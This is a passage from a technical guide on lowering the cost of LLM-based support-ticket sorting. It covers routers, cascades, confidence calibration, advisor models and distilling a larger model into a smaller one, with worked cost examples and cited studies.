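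For this task, it is better to leave the lookup to the company's software than to the model. The software already has the order number, so it can query the payments system for every ticket and put the refund and replacement dates in the prompt. That should help with the tickets where a refund arrived and the replacement then failed. Letting the model choose tools makes more sense when nobody can predict which lookup a case will need.

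### Letting the model decline

A model that has to answer every ticket will guess on the vague ones. Whether it should abstain instead depends on how much abstaining costs compared with a wrong guess. *Economic Evaluation of LLMs* (Zellinger and Thomson, 2025) assigns a dollar cost to each error, each unit of delay and each abstention, where the system gives no answer. Suppose the model can abstain by asking the customer a question, which costs the company 10 cents in handling and delay and leads to a correctly sorted ticket. If a wrong guess costs 50 cents, the model should ask whenever its chance of being wrong is above 20%.

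A small model given the option to ask a question may ask about clear tickets, which annoys customers, or it may hardly ever ask. An overall accuracy score can hide both faults, so the company should separately count the clear tickets where the model asked a question and the vague ones where it guessed.

### What escalation could save

Escalation can take several forms. A router reads the input and picks a model before either one answers. A cascade lets the smaller model answer first and passes the input to the larger one if the answer looks doubtful. In an advisor arrangement, the smaller model does the task and consults the larger one along the way.

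Suppose 20% of the company's tickets are hard. With the old prompt, the error rates are:

| | Share of tickets | Smaller model's errors | Larger model's errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 80% | 5% | 4.5% |
| Hard | 20% | 35% | 22% |
| All | 100% | 11% | 8% |

If the larger model handles exactly the hard tickets, the error rate is 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 22% = 8.4%. If the smaller model reads every ticket first, the calls cost 0.4 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.0 cents per ticket and the repairs cost 4.2 cents, for a total of 5.2 cents. This is cheaper than using either model alone and nearly as accurate as using the larger one.

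No real system will pick out the hard tickets perfectly. The same sum for less accurate ones gives:

| Which tickets go to the larger model | Share escalated | Errors | Cost per ticket |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 11.0% | 5.9 cents |
| All hard tickets and no others | 20% | 8.4% | 5.2 cents |
| 60% of hard and 10% of easy | 20% | 9.4% | 5.7 cents |
| 60% of hard and 20% of easy | 28% | 9.4% | 5.9 cents |
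| A random 20% | 20% | 10.4% | 6.2 cents |
| All (larger model alone) | 100% | 8.0% | 7.0 cents |

Escalating a ticket costs 3 cents. It lowers the error rate by 13 points on a hard ticket, which saves 6.5 cents in repairs, but by only half a point on an easy one, which saves a quarter of a cent. There are four easy tickets for every hard one, so a router that escalates every hard ticket loses the whole saving if it also escalates about a third of the easy ones.

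### How well routers choose

A simple router can compare a new ticket with old ones. It turns each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that similar texts get similar lists. It then finds the old tickets closest to the new one and picks the model that did best on them. More elaborate routers use a small model trained to predict which of the larger models will succeed.

Independent tests show that some routers save money, but many don't. *RouterArena* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 routers on 8,400 questions. Most cost about as much as always using their strongest model, because they sent it questions that a cheaper one could have answered. Two cut costs by roughly 35% while losing less than 2% in accuracy, and another matched its strongest model's accuracy at 378% of the cost. Many routers also chose a different model when someone reworded the question or added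 typing errors, which matters for support tickets.

*LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results for ten routing methods. The best saved up to 31.7% of the cost with no loss of accuracy compared with GPT-5, the strongest single model. Several did worse than using GPT-5 for everything. OpenRouter, a commercial service, was 24.7% behind GPT-5 in accuracy, but it chose from its own pool of models, so that result isn't a clean comparison of routing methods.

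In *The Routing Plateau*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran 21 routing methods on five benchmarks, and the top five differed by only 0.22 percentage points on average. The best configurations were still 10.6 to 29.4 points below a perfect router, which always picks a model that answers correctly if there is one. Their explanation is that routers mostly learn which models are good in general, so they miss the questions that only a few models get right. Thirteen times more training data, larger encoders and further training together raised accuracy by just 1.24 points. The researchers suspect that a router needs to see part of a model's attempt, which is an argument for cascades.

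Shihab, Al Ahsan and Swaqeeb (2026) argue in *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* that the perfect router is an unfair standard because it chooses based on which answers are right, information that the text of a question may not contain. Across eight small models and four benchmarks, the best real router recovered only 7.5 to 14.4% of the possible gain. After correcting for having picked the best of 11 policies, they couldn't rule out that none beat the best single model. Their test sets were small, with 200 to 300 questions per benchmark, and their intervals are deliberately cautious.

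The ticket company can see the same problem in its own results. At least one of its two models was right on 576 of the 600 tickets, so a router that always chose a correct model when there was one would have a 4% error rate, half the larger model's. Even the "perfect" router in the table above has an error rate of 8.4%, because its only information is which tickets are hard. The company's task may still be easier to route than these benchmarks, because its two models clearly differ in strength and coarse patterns such as long threads may identify many of the hard tickets.

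### Setting the threshold in a cascade

A cascade escalates a case to the larger model when the smaller model's confidence score falls below a threshold. *Is Escalation Worth It?* (Bouchard, 2026) derives where to set it. If there are several thresholds, the accuracy gained for each cent spent escalating the cases right at a threshold should be the same at all of them. Otherwise, moving some escalations from one threshold to another would raise accuracy at no extra cost.

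Escalating a message costs the ticket company 3 cents and avoiding an error saves 50 cents in repair costs, so the company should escalate when the larger model is at least 3 / 50, or 6 percentage points, more likely to be right. The smaller model's chance of error isn't enough to decide this, because if a message is so vague that both models would be guessing, escalating it wastes 3 cents.

Zellinger and Thomson give a formula that shows how much this matters:

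cascade error = (1 − p) × e₁ + p × e₂ + Cov(escalated, larger model wrong) − Cov(escalated, smaller model wrong)

Here p is the share of cases escalated, and e₁ and e₂ are the error rates of the smaller and larger models. The covariances measure how strongly escalation is associated with each model's errors. In the ticket example, perfect escalation gives an error rate of 10.4% + 2.8% − 4.8% = 8.4%, where 10.4% is the rate under random escalation. Escalating the tickets the smaller model gets wrong lowers the rate by 4.8 points, but adds 2.8 points because the larger model is also more likely to get those tickets wrong.

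Bouchard tested cascades drawn from eight models on five benchmarks, using nine kinds of confidence score. Two-model cascades beat the best single model at the same budget by 2.1 to 8.2 percentage points on average. Allowing more than two models didn't help in 118 of 135 comparisons, and never added more than 0.43 points. In simulations, a third model did help on four of the five benchmarks when the confidence score reflected only whether the current model was right. The gain disappeared when the score also reflected difficulty that the models shared.

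Cascades are less attractive when errors are expensive. On the hardest questions from a maths benchmark, Zellinger and Thomson found that the larger model alone usually beat a cascade once an error cost more than 10 cents, if speed didn't matter. The cascade that did much better than the others used Llama 3.1 405B as its smaller model, which performed weakly alone but was good at judging whether its own answers were right. Llama 3.1 405B also graded the answers, which may have made its results look a little better than they should. For the ticket company, with the imperfect escalation that gives 9.4% errors, the larger model alone becomes cheaper when a repair costs more than about $1.43.

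### Checking what the model's confidence is worth

The simplest confidence score is one the model gives with its answer. Burleigh asked three small models for the probability, from 0 to 100, that their judgement was correct, and simulated passing low-confidence cases to a larger model from the same developer. The AUROC in the table is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. Kappa measures agreement with the human raters, corrected for chance.

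| Smaller → larger model | AUROC | Escalated | Kappa: smaller alone | Kappa: cascade | Kappa: larger alone | Cost saved against larger alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 → Opus 4.6 | 0.857 | 7% | 0.783 | 0.802 | 0.819 | 76% |
| GPT-5.4 nano → GPT-5.4 | 0.757 | 47% | 0.677 | 0.763 | 0.770 | 49% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite → Pro | 0.678 | 13% | 0.740 | 0.783 | 0.810 | 81% |

The Gemini cascade did measurably worse than its larger model. Flash-Lite used only three different confidence values, all close to 100, so no threshold could separate its good answers from its bad ones. GPT-5.4 nano's confidence scores were too low, so its cascade escalated nearly half the cases. The Claude cascade worked best, but the interval for its loss against Opus runs from a gain of 0.005 to a loss of 0.039, so the loss could exceed the 0.02 that Burleigh was willing to accept. The cascade also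 cut the median Claude decision time from 5.3 seconds to 2.1, though an escalated case has to wait for both models.

Confidence was least informative on the ambiguous cases. On decisions where the three human raters disagreed, Haiku's AUROC fell to 0.62.

The ticket company therefore has to check its own model's scores before it relies on them. It asks the smaller model for a confidence score on each of the original 600 tickets, groups the tickets by score, and counts the errors that both models made in each group.

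| Stated confidence | Tickets | Smaller model wrong | Larger model wrong | Repairs saved per escalated ticket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99–100 | 300 | 18 (6%) | 17 | 0.2 cents |
| 95–98 | 180 | 20 (11%) | 13 | 1.9 cents |
| 90–94 | 80 | 15 (19%) | 10 | 3.1 cents |
| Below 90 | 40 | 13 (33%) | 8 | 6.3 cents |

The model is overconfident. When it gives a score in the low nineties, it is right only 81% of the time. If the company trusted the scores and escalated everything below 80, it would escalate very few tickets. At 3 cents per escalation, the best threshold in the table is 95. That sends 120 tickets to the larger model and leaves 56 errors, or 9.3%, at 5.7 cents per ticket. Escalating the 90–94 group is only just worthwhile, and it would not be if it avoided one fewer error, so the company should label more tickets in that range. It should then test the chosen threshold on new tickets.

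Recalibrating means converting stated scores into realistic probabilities. The company can replace each score with the measured accuracy of its group, or fit a smooth curve. *Cost-Saving LLM Cascades with Early Abstention* (2025) uses logistic regression for this. One version works on log-odds, where the log-odds of a probability p are ln(p / (1 − p)):

calibrated log-odds = a + b × stated log-odds

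With a = 0.4 and b = 0.45, which roughly fits the table, a stated 92% becomes 82% and a stated 80% becomes 74%. The company has to cap the scores at, say, 99.5%, because the log-odds of 100% are infinite. Recalibration corrects the numbers but leaves the tickets in the same order, so it can't help if the model gives every answer the same score. The company has to recalibrate again whenever it changes the prompt or the model.

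Confidence can also come from the sorter's next-token distribution, which shows how much weight the model put on the category it chose, though Burleigh notes that Anthropic doesn't release these probabilities and OpenAI withholds them for reasoning models. Another option is to ask the model afterwards whether its answer is correct and use the probability of "yes" as the score. No single score was best on all five of Bouchard's benchmarks. The best score on three of them was trained to predict the difference in correctness between the next model and the current one, which is what the threshold rule needs.

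*Cost-Saving LLM Cascades with Early Abstention* adds a second, lower threshold below which the cascade abstains without calling the larger model. For the ticket company, that would mean asking the customer a question straight away when a message is hopelessly vague.

These calculations use the old prompt. With the rewritten prompt, the smaller model already has an error rate of 9.5% and a cost of 5.2 cents per ticket. Suppose it now makes 4.5% errors on easy tickets, like the larger model, and 29.5% on hard ones. Perfect escalation would cost 5.0 cents per ticket, saving less than 0.2 cents. Escalating 60% of the hard tickets and 10% of the easy ones would lower the error rate to 8.6% but raise the cost to 5.3 cents. General escalation would then save money only if a repair cost more than about 67 cents, so the company has more reason to escalate only the battery reports.

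### A smaller model that consults a larger one

On a long task, a smaller model that takes 40 steps may need help with only two of them. Anthropic's *The advisor strategy* (April 2026) introduced a tool that lets a smaller Claude model consult a larger one partway through a task. The larger model reads the whole record so far and returns a plan, a correction or a signal to stop. The smaller model then continues, and it writes everything the user sees.

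On SWE-bench Multilingual, a set of coding problems in nine programming languages, Sonnet 4.6 with Opus 4.6 as its advisor scored 2.7 points higher than Sonnet alone and cost 11.9% less per task. Anthropic averaged the scores over five trials of 300 problems. The setups differed in more than the advisor, since Sonnet alone used extended reasoning, while Sonnet with the advisor had it turned off and followed a special coding prompt. On BrowseComp, a test of finding information on the web, an Opus advisor raised Haiku 4.5's score from 19.7% to 41.2%. That was still 29% below Sonnet's score, but each task cost 85% less than with Sonnet. Somebody moving a task down from Opus also needs to compare the results with Opus alone, and Anthropic advises customers to run all three setups on their own tests.

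The smaller model decides when to ask for help, and it often gets the timing wrong. According to Anthropic's newer documentation, *Advisor tool*, Haiku tends to consult the advisor too rarely on coding tasks. A stricter prompt raised its pass rate by about 7.5 points on an internal coding benchmark, but a similar prompt lowered the pass rate by about 4 points on a web-browsing benchmark. A reminder early in the task raised Haiku's pass rates by about 7 points. But on tasks where the model normally first consulted the advisor at the seventh step or later, a reminder at the second step was associated with a drop of 3 to 4 points, perhaps because the advisor had little information that early.

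The advice itself can be expensive. On hard reasoning problems, the advisor wrote about 4,200 to 5,900 tokens per call without a limit. A cap of 2,048 tokens reduced the length about sevenfold with no detectable loss of quality, though a test with only 40 problems per setting could easily have missed a small loss. A cap of 1,024 cut off about one answer in ten. According to the documentation, the benefit of the advice shrinks as the smaller model's ability approaches the advisor's.

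Anthropic also describes the reverse arrangement, in which a larger model plans the job and gives most of the work to cheaper models. This suits work that divides into many separate pieces, such as reading hundreds of documents, but every job still needs the larger model.

Neither arrangement suits ticket sorting. Even on lighter work, an advisor typically writes 1,400 to 1,800 tokens per call, including its reasoning. At Opus 5.5's price of $20 per million output tokens, that costs 2.8 to 3.6 cents, not counting input tokens, while the larger model can sort the ticket itself for 3 cents.

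## Fine-tuning the smaller model on the larger model's outputs

With its rewritten prompt, the ticket company's smaller model sorts 90.5% of tickets correctly, and the larger one sorts 92%. If the company wants to cut the remaining errors without escalating more tickets, it can train the smaller model. In off-policy distillation, the larger model (the teacher) answers thousands of inputs, and the smaller model (the student) trains on those answers rather than on its own attempts.

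A student that copied the larger model perfectly would still misroute 8% of tickets. At 0.4 cents a call plus 4.0 cents for fixing misrouted tickets, it would cost 4.4 cents per ticket, only 0.8 cents less than the smaller model with its new prompt. A company with 5,000 tickets a day would need about 17 months to recover the cost of a $20,000 project. To do better, the company would need to train the student on answers that are more accurate than the ones the larger model usually gives.

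### Getting good answers from the teacher

The teacher's prompt can determine whether fine-tuning helps the student. In *Knowledge Distillation Using Frontier Open-Source LLMs*, Shirgaonkar, Pandey and colleagues (2024) used Llama 3.1 405B, then Meta's largest open model, to teach the 8- and 70-billion-weight versions to write dense summaries. They measured density as the number of a document's named people, places and other entities that a summary included per token. When the teacher used a plain prompt, training made both students worse on all three collections of documents. The teacher then used a long prompt that made it write several summaries of each document. On government reports, the 8-billion-weight student rose from 0.0517 to 0.0626, which beat the teacher with the plain prompt (0.0526) and came close to the teacher with the long one (0.0659). Density is a narrow measure, since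 a summary crammed with names can be hard to read.

The company pays for each training answer once, so it can spend more on each one than on an ordinary call. Suppose it draws 20,000 tickets at random from the past few months and adds 1,000 battery reports, because the random sample would contain only about 400 of them. With the rewritten prompt, the larger model costs 3.4 cents per ticket, so 21,000 answers cost $714, or $357 in overnight batches. Even five answers per ticket would cost only $1,785 in batches. The answers already in the company's logs are free, but they come from the old prompt. Logs can also expire; OpenAI, for example, keeps stored responses for 30 days by default.

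The training tickets should look like the ones the student will see. In Amazon Science's *Domain data trumps teacher knowledge for distilling NLU models*, students trained only on inputs from their own task did better than students also trained on generic text. A team without enough real inputs can ask a model to invent some. Gudibande and colleagues generated their 6,000 training questions this way, starting from ten real ones and showing ChatGPT five examples at a time. Invented tickets will probably be tidier than real ones, so a company with an archive of real tickets should use those.

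### Filtering the answers

*Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase, 2026) describes the usual filter, which keeps an example only if the teacher's final answer matches a known correct one. The ticket company doesn't have 21,000 correct answers, but it knows which team finally dealt with each ticket. If that team matches the teacher's answer, the label is probably right. The filter will miss some cases where the teacher and the company made the same mistake, which would be a serious fault in a test set but does less harm in training data.

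Suppose the teacher and the final team disagree on 7% of the tickets, or 1,470. These are mostly the hard tickets, so discarding them would leave the student with few examples of the kind it gets wrong. If a person can settle each one in a minute, reviewing them all takes about 25 hours and costs about $735. The corrected examples could also make the student better than its teacher.

The next step is to remove most near-duplicates. If one outage produced 80 nearly identical complaints, the company should keep only a handful, or the student will learn that outage at the expense of everything else. The company must also remove from the training data every ticket that appears in its evaluation sets, along with close copies and other messages from the same incidents. Gudibande and colleagues dropped any test question that scored above 20% against a training example on BLEU, a measure of shared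 word sequences. Support messages share many stock phrases, so a ticket sorter would probably need a higher cutoff, which someone should set by reading the closest pairs.

### What the training minimises

Training adjusts the student's weights to reduce a number called the loss. When the student trains on the teacher's sampled text, the loss for one example is

loss = − Σₜ ln s(yₜ)

Here yₜ is the teacher's token at position t, and s(yₜ) is the probability the student assigns to that token, given the input and the teacher's earlier tokens. If the teacher wrote "repairs" and the student gave it a probability of 0.9, the loss is 0.11. At a probability of 0.2, the loss is 1.61 and the weights change more. This method needs only the teacher's text, so it works with any model whose answers the company may use.

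If the teacher's full next-token distribution is available, the student can learn from every token the teacher considered:

loss = − T² × Σₜ Σᵥ q(v) × ln s(v)

The inner sum runs over all tokens v in the vocabulary, and q(v) and s(v) are the teacher's and student's probabilities for v at position t. Both come from raw scores z, which the software divides by a temperature T before converting them to probabilities:

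q(v) = exp(z(v) / T) / Σᵤ exp(z(u) / T)

At T = 1 the model's probabilities are unchanged, and a higher T makes them more even. Suppose the teacher gives a ticket 90% "repairs", 9% "refunds" and 1% "safety". At T = 2 these become 70%, 22% and 7%, so the student gets a stronger signal that "refunds" was the nearest alternative. Raising T also shrinks the gradients by a factor of roughly T², so the formula multiplies by T² to compensate. For a fixed teacher, minimising this loss is the same as minimising the KL divergence, a measure of how far the student's distribution is from the teacher's.

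This version needs the teacher's probability for every token, which providers of closed models seldom release. The two models must also divide text into the same tokens. Kajitsuka and colleagues say most distillation of reasoning uses sampled text for these two reasons. In practice, a team needs an open-weight teacher, usually from the student's own family.

Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* explains that sampled text gives an unbiased estimate of the teacher's distribution, so with enough samples the two losses have the same aim, but the full distribution carries more information per example. A ticket company with a closed teacher could get part of that benefit by collecting five answers per ticket, since four "repairs" and one "refunds" are a rough version of an 80/20 distribution. If it sets the sampling temperature to zero to get steady answers, it loses this information, because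 the teacher then gives its most likely answer nearly every time.

### How many examples, and how much of the model to train

OpenAI's guide suggests starting with 50 examples, which is a sensible number for teaching a format. The ticket sorter already sorts nine out of ten tickets correctly, so 50 ordinary tickets would include about five it gets wrong, too few to teach it much. A pilot would have to use tickets the sorter gets wrong, or a few thousand ordinary ones.

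Harder skills need far more data. Thinking Machines trained an 8-billion-weight model on a larger model's solutions to 400,000 reasoning problems, and it scored 60% on AIME 2024, a school mathematics competition. After the first 50,000 to 100,000 problems, each doubling of the data added about the same number of points. If that trend continued, reaching 70% would take about 2 million problems.

The company can decide whether to buy more data in the same way, by training on 5,000, 10,000 and 20,000 tickets and plotting the scores. If the last doubling raised the score by half a point, another might raise it by about as much. Half a point saves 0.25 cents per ticket, or about $4,600 a year at 5,000 tickets a day. Answering and checking another 21,000 tickets costs about $1,100, so they would still be worth buying.

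A team also chooses how many weights to train. Full fine-tuning can change all of them. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to each large table of weights. If W is a table with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, the model uses

W + B × A

where B has 4,096 rows and only, say, 32 columns, and A has 32 rows and 4,096 columns. The number 32 is the rank. Training then changes about 262,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. It needs much less memory, and one copy of the original model can serve several tasks by switching adapters.

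LoRA's drawback is that the small adapter it adds to a model can store only a limited amount of information. In Thinking Machines' experiments, adapters of rank 32 trailed full fine-tuning by 13% on the large mathematics dataset. A few thousand sorted tickets contain much less for an adapter to learn, so LoRA is a reasonable first try. With a very small student, though, full fine-tuning takes little computing power anyway. Zagyva, Stergiadis and colleagues (2025), in *Speed Without Sacrifice*, fully fine-tuned a model with 1.1 billion weights in two to three hours on a single graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory. Training their 70-billion-weight teacher took 16 much larger cards for seven to eight hours.

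### Choosing a checkpoint and testing it

Training usually goes through the examples several times. Each pass is called an epoch, and the training software can save a copy of the model, called a checkpoint, after each one. The company scores every checkpoint on 1,000 labelled check tickets that are in neither the training data nor the final test. Before training, the smaller model gets 905 of these tickets right.

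| Epoch | Loss on training tickets | Check tickets right (of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.31 | 914 |
| 2 | 0.22 | 923 |
| 3 | 0.14 | 926 |
| 4 | 0.07 | 921 |
| 5 | 0.03 | 917 |

The training loss keeps falling, but the check score drops after the third epoch because the student has begun to memorise its examples. The scores for epochs 2 and 3 are too close to show which is better. The company might choose epoch 2, since Kajitsuka and colleagues found signs that students whose weights changed less also lost less of their earlier ability. But OpenAI's service keeps only the last three checkpoints, so after these five epochs the company would have to use epoch 3.

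The final test uses the 600 fresh tickets from the prompt experiment, which nobody has read or trained on. Suppose the trained student gets 555 right, or 92.5%, against 552 for the larger model. The student alone is right on 30 tickets, and the larger model alone is right on 27. The student is thus 0.5 points more accurate, with a 95% interval from 2.0 points worse to 3.0 points better, well inside the 5-point margin. With the short original prompt and a line of product facts, a call still costs about 0.4 cents, and a sorted ticket costs 4.2 cents, a cent less than before training. The project pays for itself in about 13 months.

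The smaller model had already met the margin without training, so the company should also compare the trained model with the untrained one, which got 543 tickets right. If only the trained model is right on 26 tickets and only the untrained one on 14, the gain is 2.0 points, with an interval from −0.1 to 4.1. The company would earn back its $20,000 in about six months if the gain is at the top of that range, and never if it is at the bottom. It will have spent most of the money before it has this result, so it makes sense to begin with a cheap pilot.

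Suppose the student's accuracy on the 200 fresh battery reports rises from 82% to 90%, and the larger model's is 92%. If the two models differ on 20 reports, the confidence interval for the loss in accuracy runs from about −2 to 6 points. A 6-point loss would be too much for a fire hazard, so the company should keep sending suspected battery reports to the larger model.

### Training on reasoning as well as answers

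A training example can contain only the teacher's answer, or it can include the steps that led to it. Shirgaonkar and colleagues had a 405-billion-weight teacher reason through each question, but trained the students only on its final answers. On GSM8K, a set of multi-step school mathematics problems, the 8-billion-weight student scored 15.5%, while the same model without fine-tuning scored 57.3% when prompted to reason first. On QASC, whose questions require combining a few facts, the student scored 82.5%, slightly better than the 81.6% the model scored by reasoning without fine-tuning. Training on answers alone therefore seems to work when a model can reach the answer directly.

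For longer problems, the student has to learn to write the steps. The loss on sampled text then covers the reasoning and the answer together. Some researchers weight the two parts separately:

loss = loss on the answer + λ × loss on the reasoning

Shirgaonkar and colleagues point out that this adds another setting to tune and that commercial tuning services seldom let customers change the loss.

A teacher can reach the right category for a bad reason, so checking the final answer doesn't guarantee that the steps are sound. Providers of closed models also often hide the reasoning. The company can ask the teacher to write a short explanation before the category, such as "refund arrived, replacement now faulty" before "repairs". That would be useful for the tickets where the student lost track of what had happened or reasoned badly. The student then has to write the explanation too, which makes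 every call a little longer.

The student can also go wrong on long outputs because it learns to continue from the teacher's earlier steps, but in use it continues from its own. If it makes an early mistake that the teacher never makes, it is soon in a situation it never saw in training. This hardly matters when the output is a one-word category, but it can ruin a long calculation.

### Training the prompt into the weights

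The teacher and student don't have to use the same prompt. The teacher can answer with a long, careful prompt, and the company can then train the student on those answers, paired with the same inputs and a short prompt. After training, the student answers as if it had been given the long prompt. This is called prompt distillation or context distillation. When Shirgaonkar and colleagues used it for summaries, the teacher's instructions took about 400 tokens and the student's about 25. A thousand summaries cost $8.74 from the teacher with its long prompt and $0.36 from the 8-billion-weight student, although most of that difference comes from the student's smaller size.

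The benefits of fine-tuning listed in OpenAI's *Model optimization* include shorter prompts and the ability to use more examples than fit in a single request. How much a shorter prompt saves depends on the number of tokens removed and the volume of calls. The ticket company's rewrite added 1,000 tokens, or 0.04 cents per call, so dropping it saves about $730 a year. Dropping a 10,000-token manual at the same volume would save about $7,300 a year.

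Changing a rule that the student learned through fine-tuning means training the student again, so it makes sense to teach only the stable rules this way, such as what counts as a shipping problem, and to put anything that changes, such as prices and product names, in the prompt. The training examples should then include the same short prompt that the student will see in production.

### Small models at a travel company

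Work at the travel site Booking.com is a good test of the method because Zagyva and colleagues compared the student with both its teacher and a prompted GPT-4o. The model reads a customer's conversation with a trip planner, or a typed search, and fills in up to 35 fields, such as the destination. People labelled about 9,000 examples. The team trained the teacher, Llama 3.1 70B, on these and had it label 17,000 more inputs from the live site. They then repeated the human examples until these made up half of a 34,000-example training set for the student, TinyLlama, which has 1.1 billion weights. Results are scored by F1, which combines the share of extracted fields that are correct with the share of correct fields that the model found.

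| Model | Trip planner | Search | Typical response time, trip planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, three examples in the prompt | 77.8 | 66.1 | 1.7 seconds |
| TinyLlama, human examples only | 89.4 | 85.8 | 0.4 seconds |
| TinyLlama, human and teacher examples | 91.4 | 88.8 | 0.5 seconds |
| Llama 3.1 70B, the teacher | 91.7 | 89.1 | 3.1 seconds |

Fine-tuning on the teacher's 17,000 answers closed most of the gap between teacher and student. Amazon Science (2026), describing the same work, reports that more than 90% of the gap was closed. Calculated from the scores in the table, the share is 87% for the trip planner and 91% for search. With Medusa, a technique that predicts several tokens at once, the student's typical time on the trip planner fell to 0.15 seconds.

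Most of the student's lead over GPT-4o came from the human labels. They followed Booking.com's conventions for filling in each of the 35 fields, and three examples can't convey all of those. A stronger current model with a long, careful prompt would probably do better than GPT-4o did. A team moving a task from a prompted larger model usually doesn't have 9,000 human labels, so it should expect its student to do about as well as the teacher's own answers, and better only where people correct them.

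The company's second project is closer to that situation. GPT-4 wrote descriptions of about 10,000 hotels and other lodgings for $355, and the company trained TinyLlama on them. The test compared new descriptions with 273 that content experts had edited. TinyLlama's wording overlapped with the experts' by 58.4%, slightly more than GPT-4's 57.5%. Because the experts had started from GPT-4's drafts, this mainly tests how well TinyLlama copied the house style and is weak evidence of whether the descriptions were accurate.

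### When a stronger teacher teaches worse

A stronger teacher gets more answers right, but its answers may be harder for a small student to learn from. Li, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, trained ten students on solutions to 7,500 mathematics problems. They compared training on long, exploratory reasoning with training on short solutions, using a different 32-billion-weight model to write each kind. They also compared a teacher with 72 billion weights to one with 3 billion. The table gives average scores on five mathematics tests for the students from the Qwen family.

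| Student's weights | Long reasoning | Short reasoning | 72-billion teacher | 3-billion teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 14.8 | 19.5 | 16.9 | 20.4 |
| 1.5 billion | 27.0 | 34.2 | 32.2 | 33.0 |
| 3 billion | 40.3 | 43.4 | 39.7 | 39.4 |
| 7 billion | 48.9 | 47.2 | 48.9 | 42.3 |
| 14 billion | 59.2 | 54.3 | 52.9 | 49.9 |
| 32 billion | 73.0 | 59.3 | 59.5 | 53.0 |

The smallest students learned more from short solutions and from the small teacher, while the larger ones learned more from long reasoning and the large teacher. Li and colleagues call this the learnability gap. Long reasoning contains many second thoughts and changes of direction, very unlike what a small model would write by itself. In one example, a student that had copied this style kept repeating its thoughts and never stopped. A small model that already specialised in mathematics had less trouble, so missing background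 knowledge may be part of the cause.

To fix this, they mix the two kinds of data. When one fifth of the examples had long reasoning and the rest had short solutions, the 3-billion-weight student averaged 45.9, compared with 43.4 when trained only on short solutions and 40.3 when trained only on long reasoning. All the tests were in mathematics.

Kajitsuka and colleagues reran these experiments and also scored each student before training. In most cases, training had made the student worse, so the original study had often compared two methods that were both harmful. A team that gets this result is better off using the untrained student. Kajitsuka and colleagues also found that one remedy from earlier work had seemed to help largely because its settings changed the weights less.

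They then chose 15 reasoning puzzles on which the teachers were far ahead of the students, and let each teacher contribute every answer it got right. Li and colleagues had kept only the problems that both teachers solved, which removes much of a stronger teacher's advantage. Training now helped on most tasks. Small students learned better from the weaker teacher on eight of the eleven tasks where training with both a small and a large teacher reliably worked. They learned better from the teacher with shorter reasoning on only two of ten. When one teacher was much more accurate than the other, its students did as well or better. That advantage came mostly from having more correct examples rather than better explanations. These are mainly single runs on small tests, so the result for any one puzzle is uncertain.

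Other work also finds that a teacher's strength is a poor guide to its value. In *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (2026), teachers with 671 and 235 billion weights often produced weaker students than one with 32 billion, and teachers from an unrelated model family often did badly. *When Less Data Favors Smaller Teachers* (2026) tested whether tuning the temperature would fix the problem when 90% of the training data was missing. After tuning, students of the wider of two teacher networks reached 47.3%, and students of the narrower one reached 63.7%. This suggests that the sharpness of the teacher's probabilities doesn't fully explain the mismatch, although it isn't clear how far the result applies to large language models.

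Hu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *When the Strongest Teacher Is Not the Best Teacher*, choose between answers instead of teachers. They collect correct answers to each question from up to 30 models and estimate how much each answer would force the student to change:

cost = (1 − λ) × a² × |A|² + λ × a × q × (A · Q)

Here a is the answer's surprise, the average negative log-probability per token under the student, and q is the same for the question. A and Q are averages of the student's internal representations of the answer and the question, and λ balances the two terms. The method picks an answer at random from the lowest-scoring group for each question, trains the student, and scores the answers again. Across six tests, a student with 7 billion weights averaged 60.3, against 56.8 with the best alternative method. Choosing answers only for their low surprise gave 31.5.

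Few companies will collect answers from 30 models. It is more practical to use the strongest teacher by default, ask it for short explanations if the student is very small, and try a second teacher on a few thousand examples if the student doesn't improve. In ticket sorting, the answer is a single word, so the teacher's accuracy matters far more than its style.

### Does imitation copy only the style?

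The best-known objection to distillation comes from Gudibande and colleagues, who found that students copy a stronger model's style without becoming as accurate. As they trained models on more of ChatGPT's conversations, the share of answers with an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the students did so 81% of the time, up from 13%. On Natural Questions, a test of facts from Wikipedia, the same kind of training lowered a 13-billion-parameter model's score from 20% to 15%.

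Their results for a single task were different. When the model trained only on questions resembling those in the test, its score rose from 20% to 27%, compared with 31% for ChatGPT. The Booking.com results also support the conclusion that a company can get close to the teacher on a single task with a few thousand relevant examples.

Later work has weakened the objection for reasoning tasks. Thinking Machines' student scored 60% on AIME after training on a larger model's solutions, and an 8-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek's reasoning scored 86%. Their training text contained worked solutions and not just finished replies, which gave them much more to learn from. They also started from far better base models than the ones available in 2023, and Gudibande and colleagues had argued that a better base model would help more than extra imitation data. Kajitsuka and colleagues found that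 training on a teacher's answers can still lower the score of a student that was already good at the task.

The objection still applies to facts and to any task where a person or model judges the answers by how they read. If the ticket company trained a student to draft replies, the drafts would soon sound like the larger model's, and reviewers would probably approve of them. The company would need to check separately that the refund dates and warranty terms were right.

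### How training can teach a model to make things up

A student can also learn to guess. Suppose a ticket reads "My Kestrel 3 has stopped working", and the teacher replies that the two-year warranty covers it. If the student has never come across the Kestrel 3, nothing in the ticket or the student's weights points to "two years", but training still makes that answer more likely. The student may memorise this one fact, but it may also learn to state a warranty period confidently whenever a customer names an unfamiliar product, even one that has no warranty.

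*Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024) gives evidence for this account. When models were asked questions beyond their knowledge, their invented answers tended to resemble the answers in the unfamiliar training examples. Changing those examples changed the behaviour, so a model could learn to say "I don't know" if its unfamiliar examples ended that way. Drawing on other researchers' arguments, Gudibande and colleagues similarly suggest that it may be better not to imitate a stronger model when doing so means teaching new facts.

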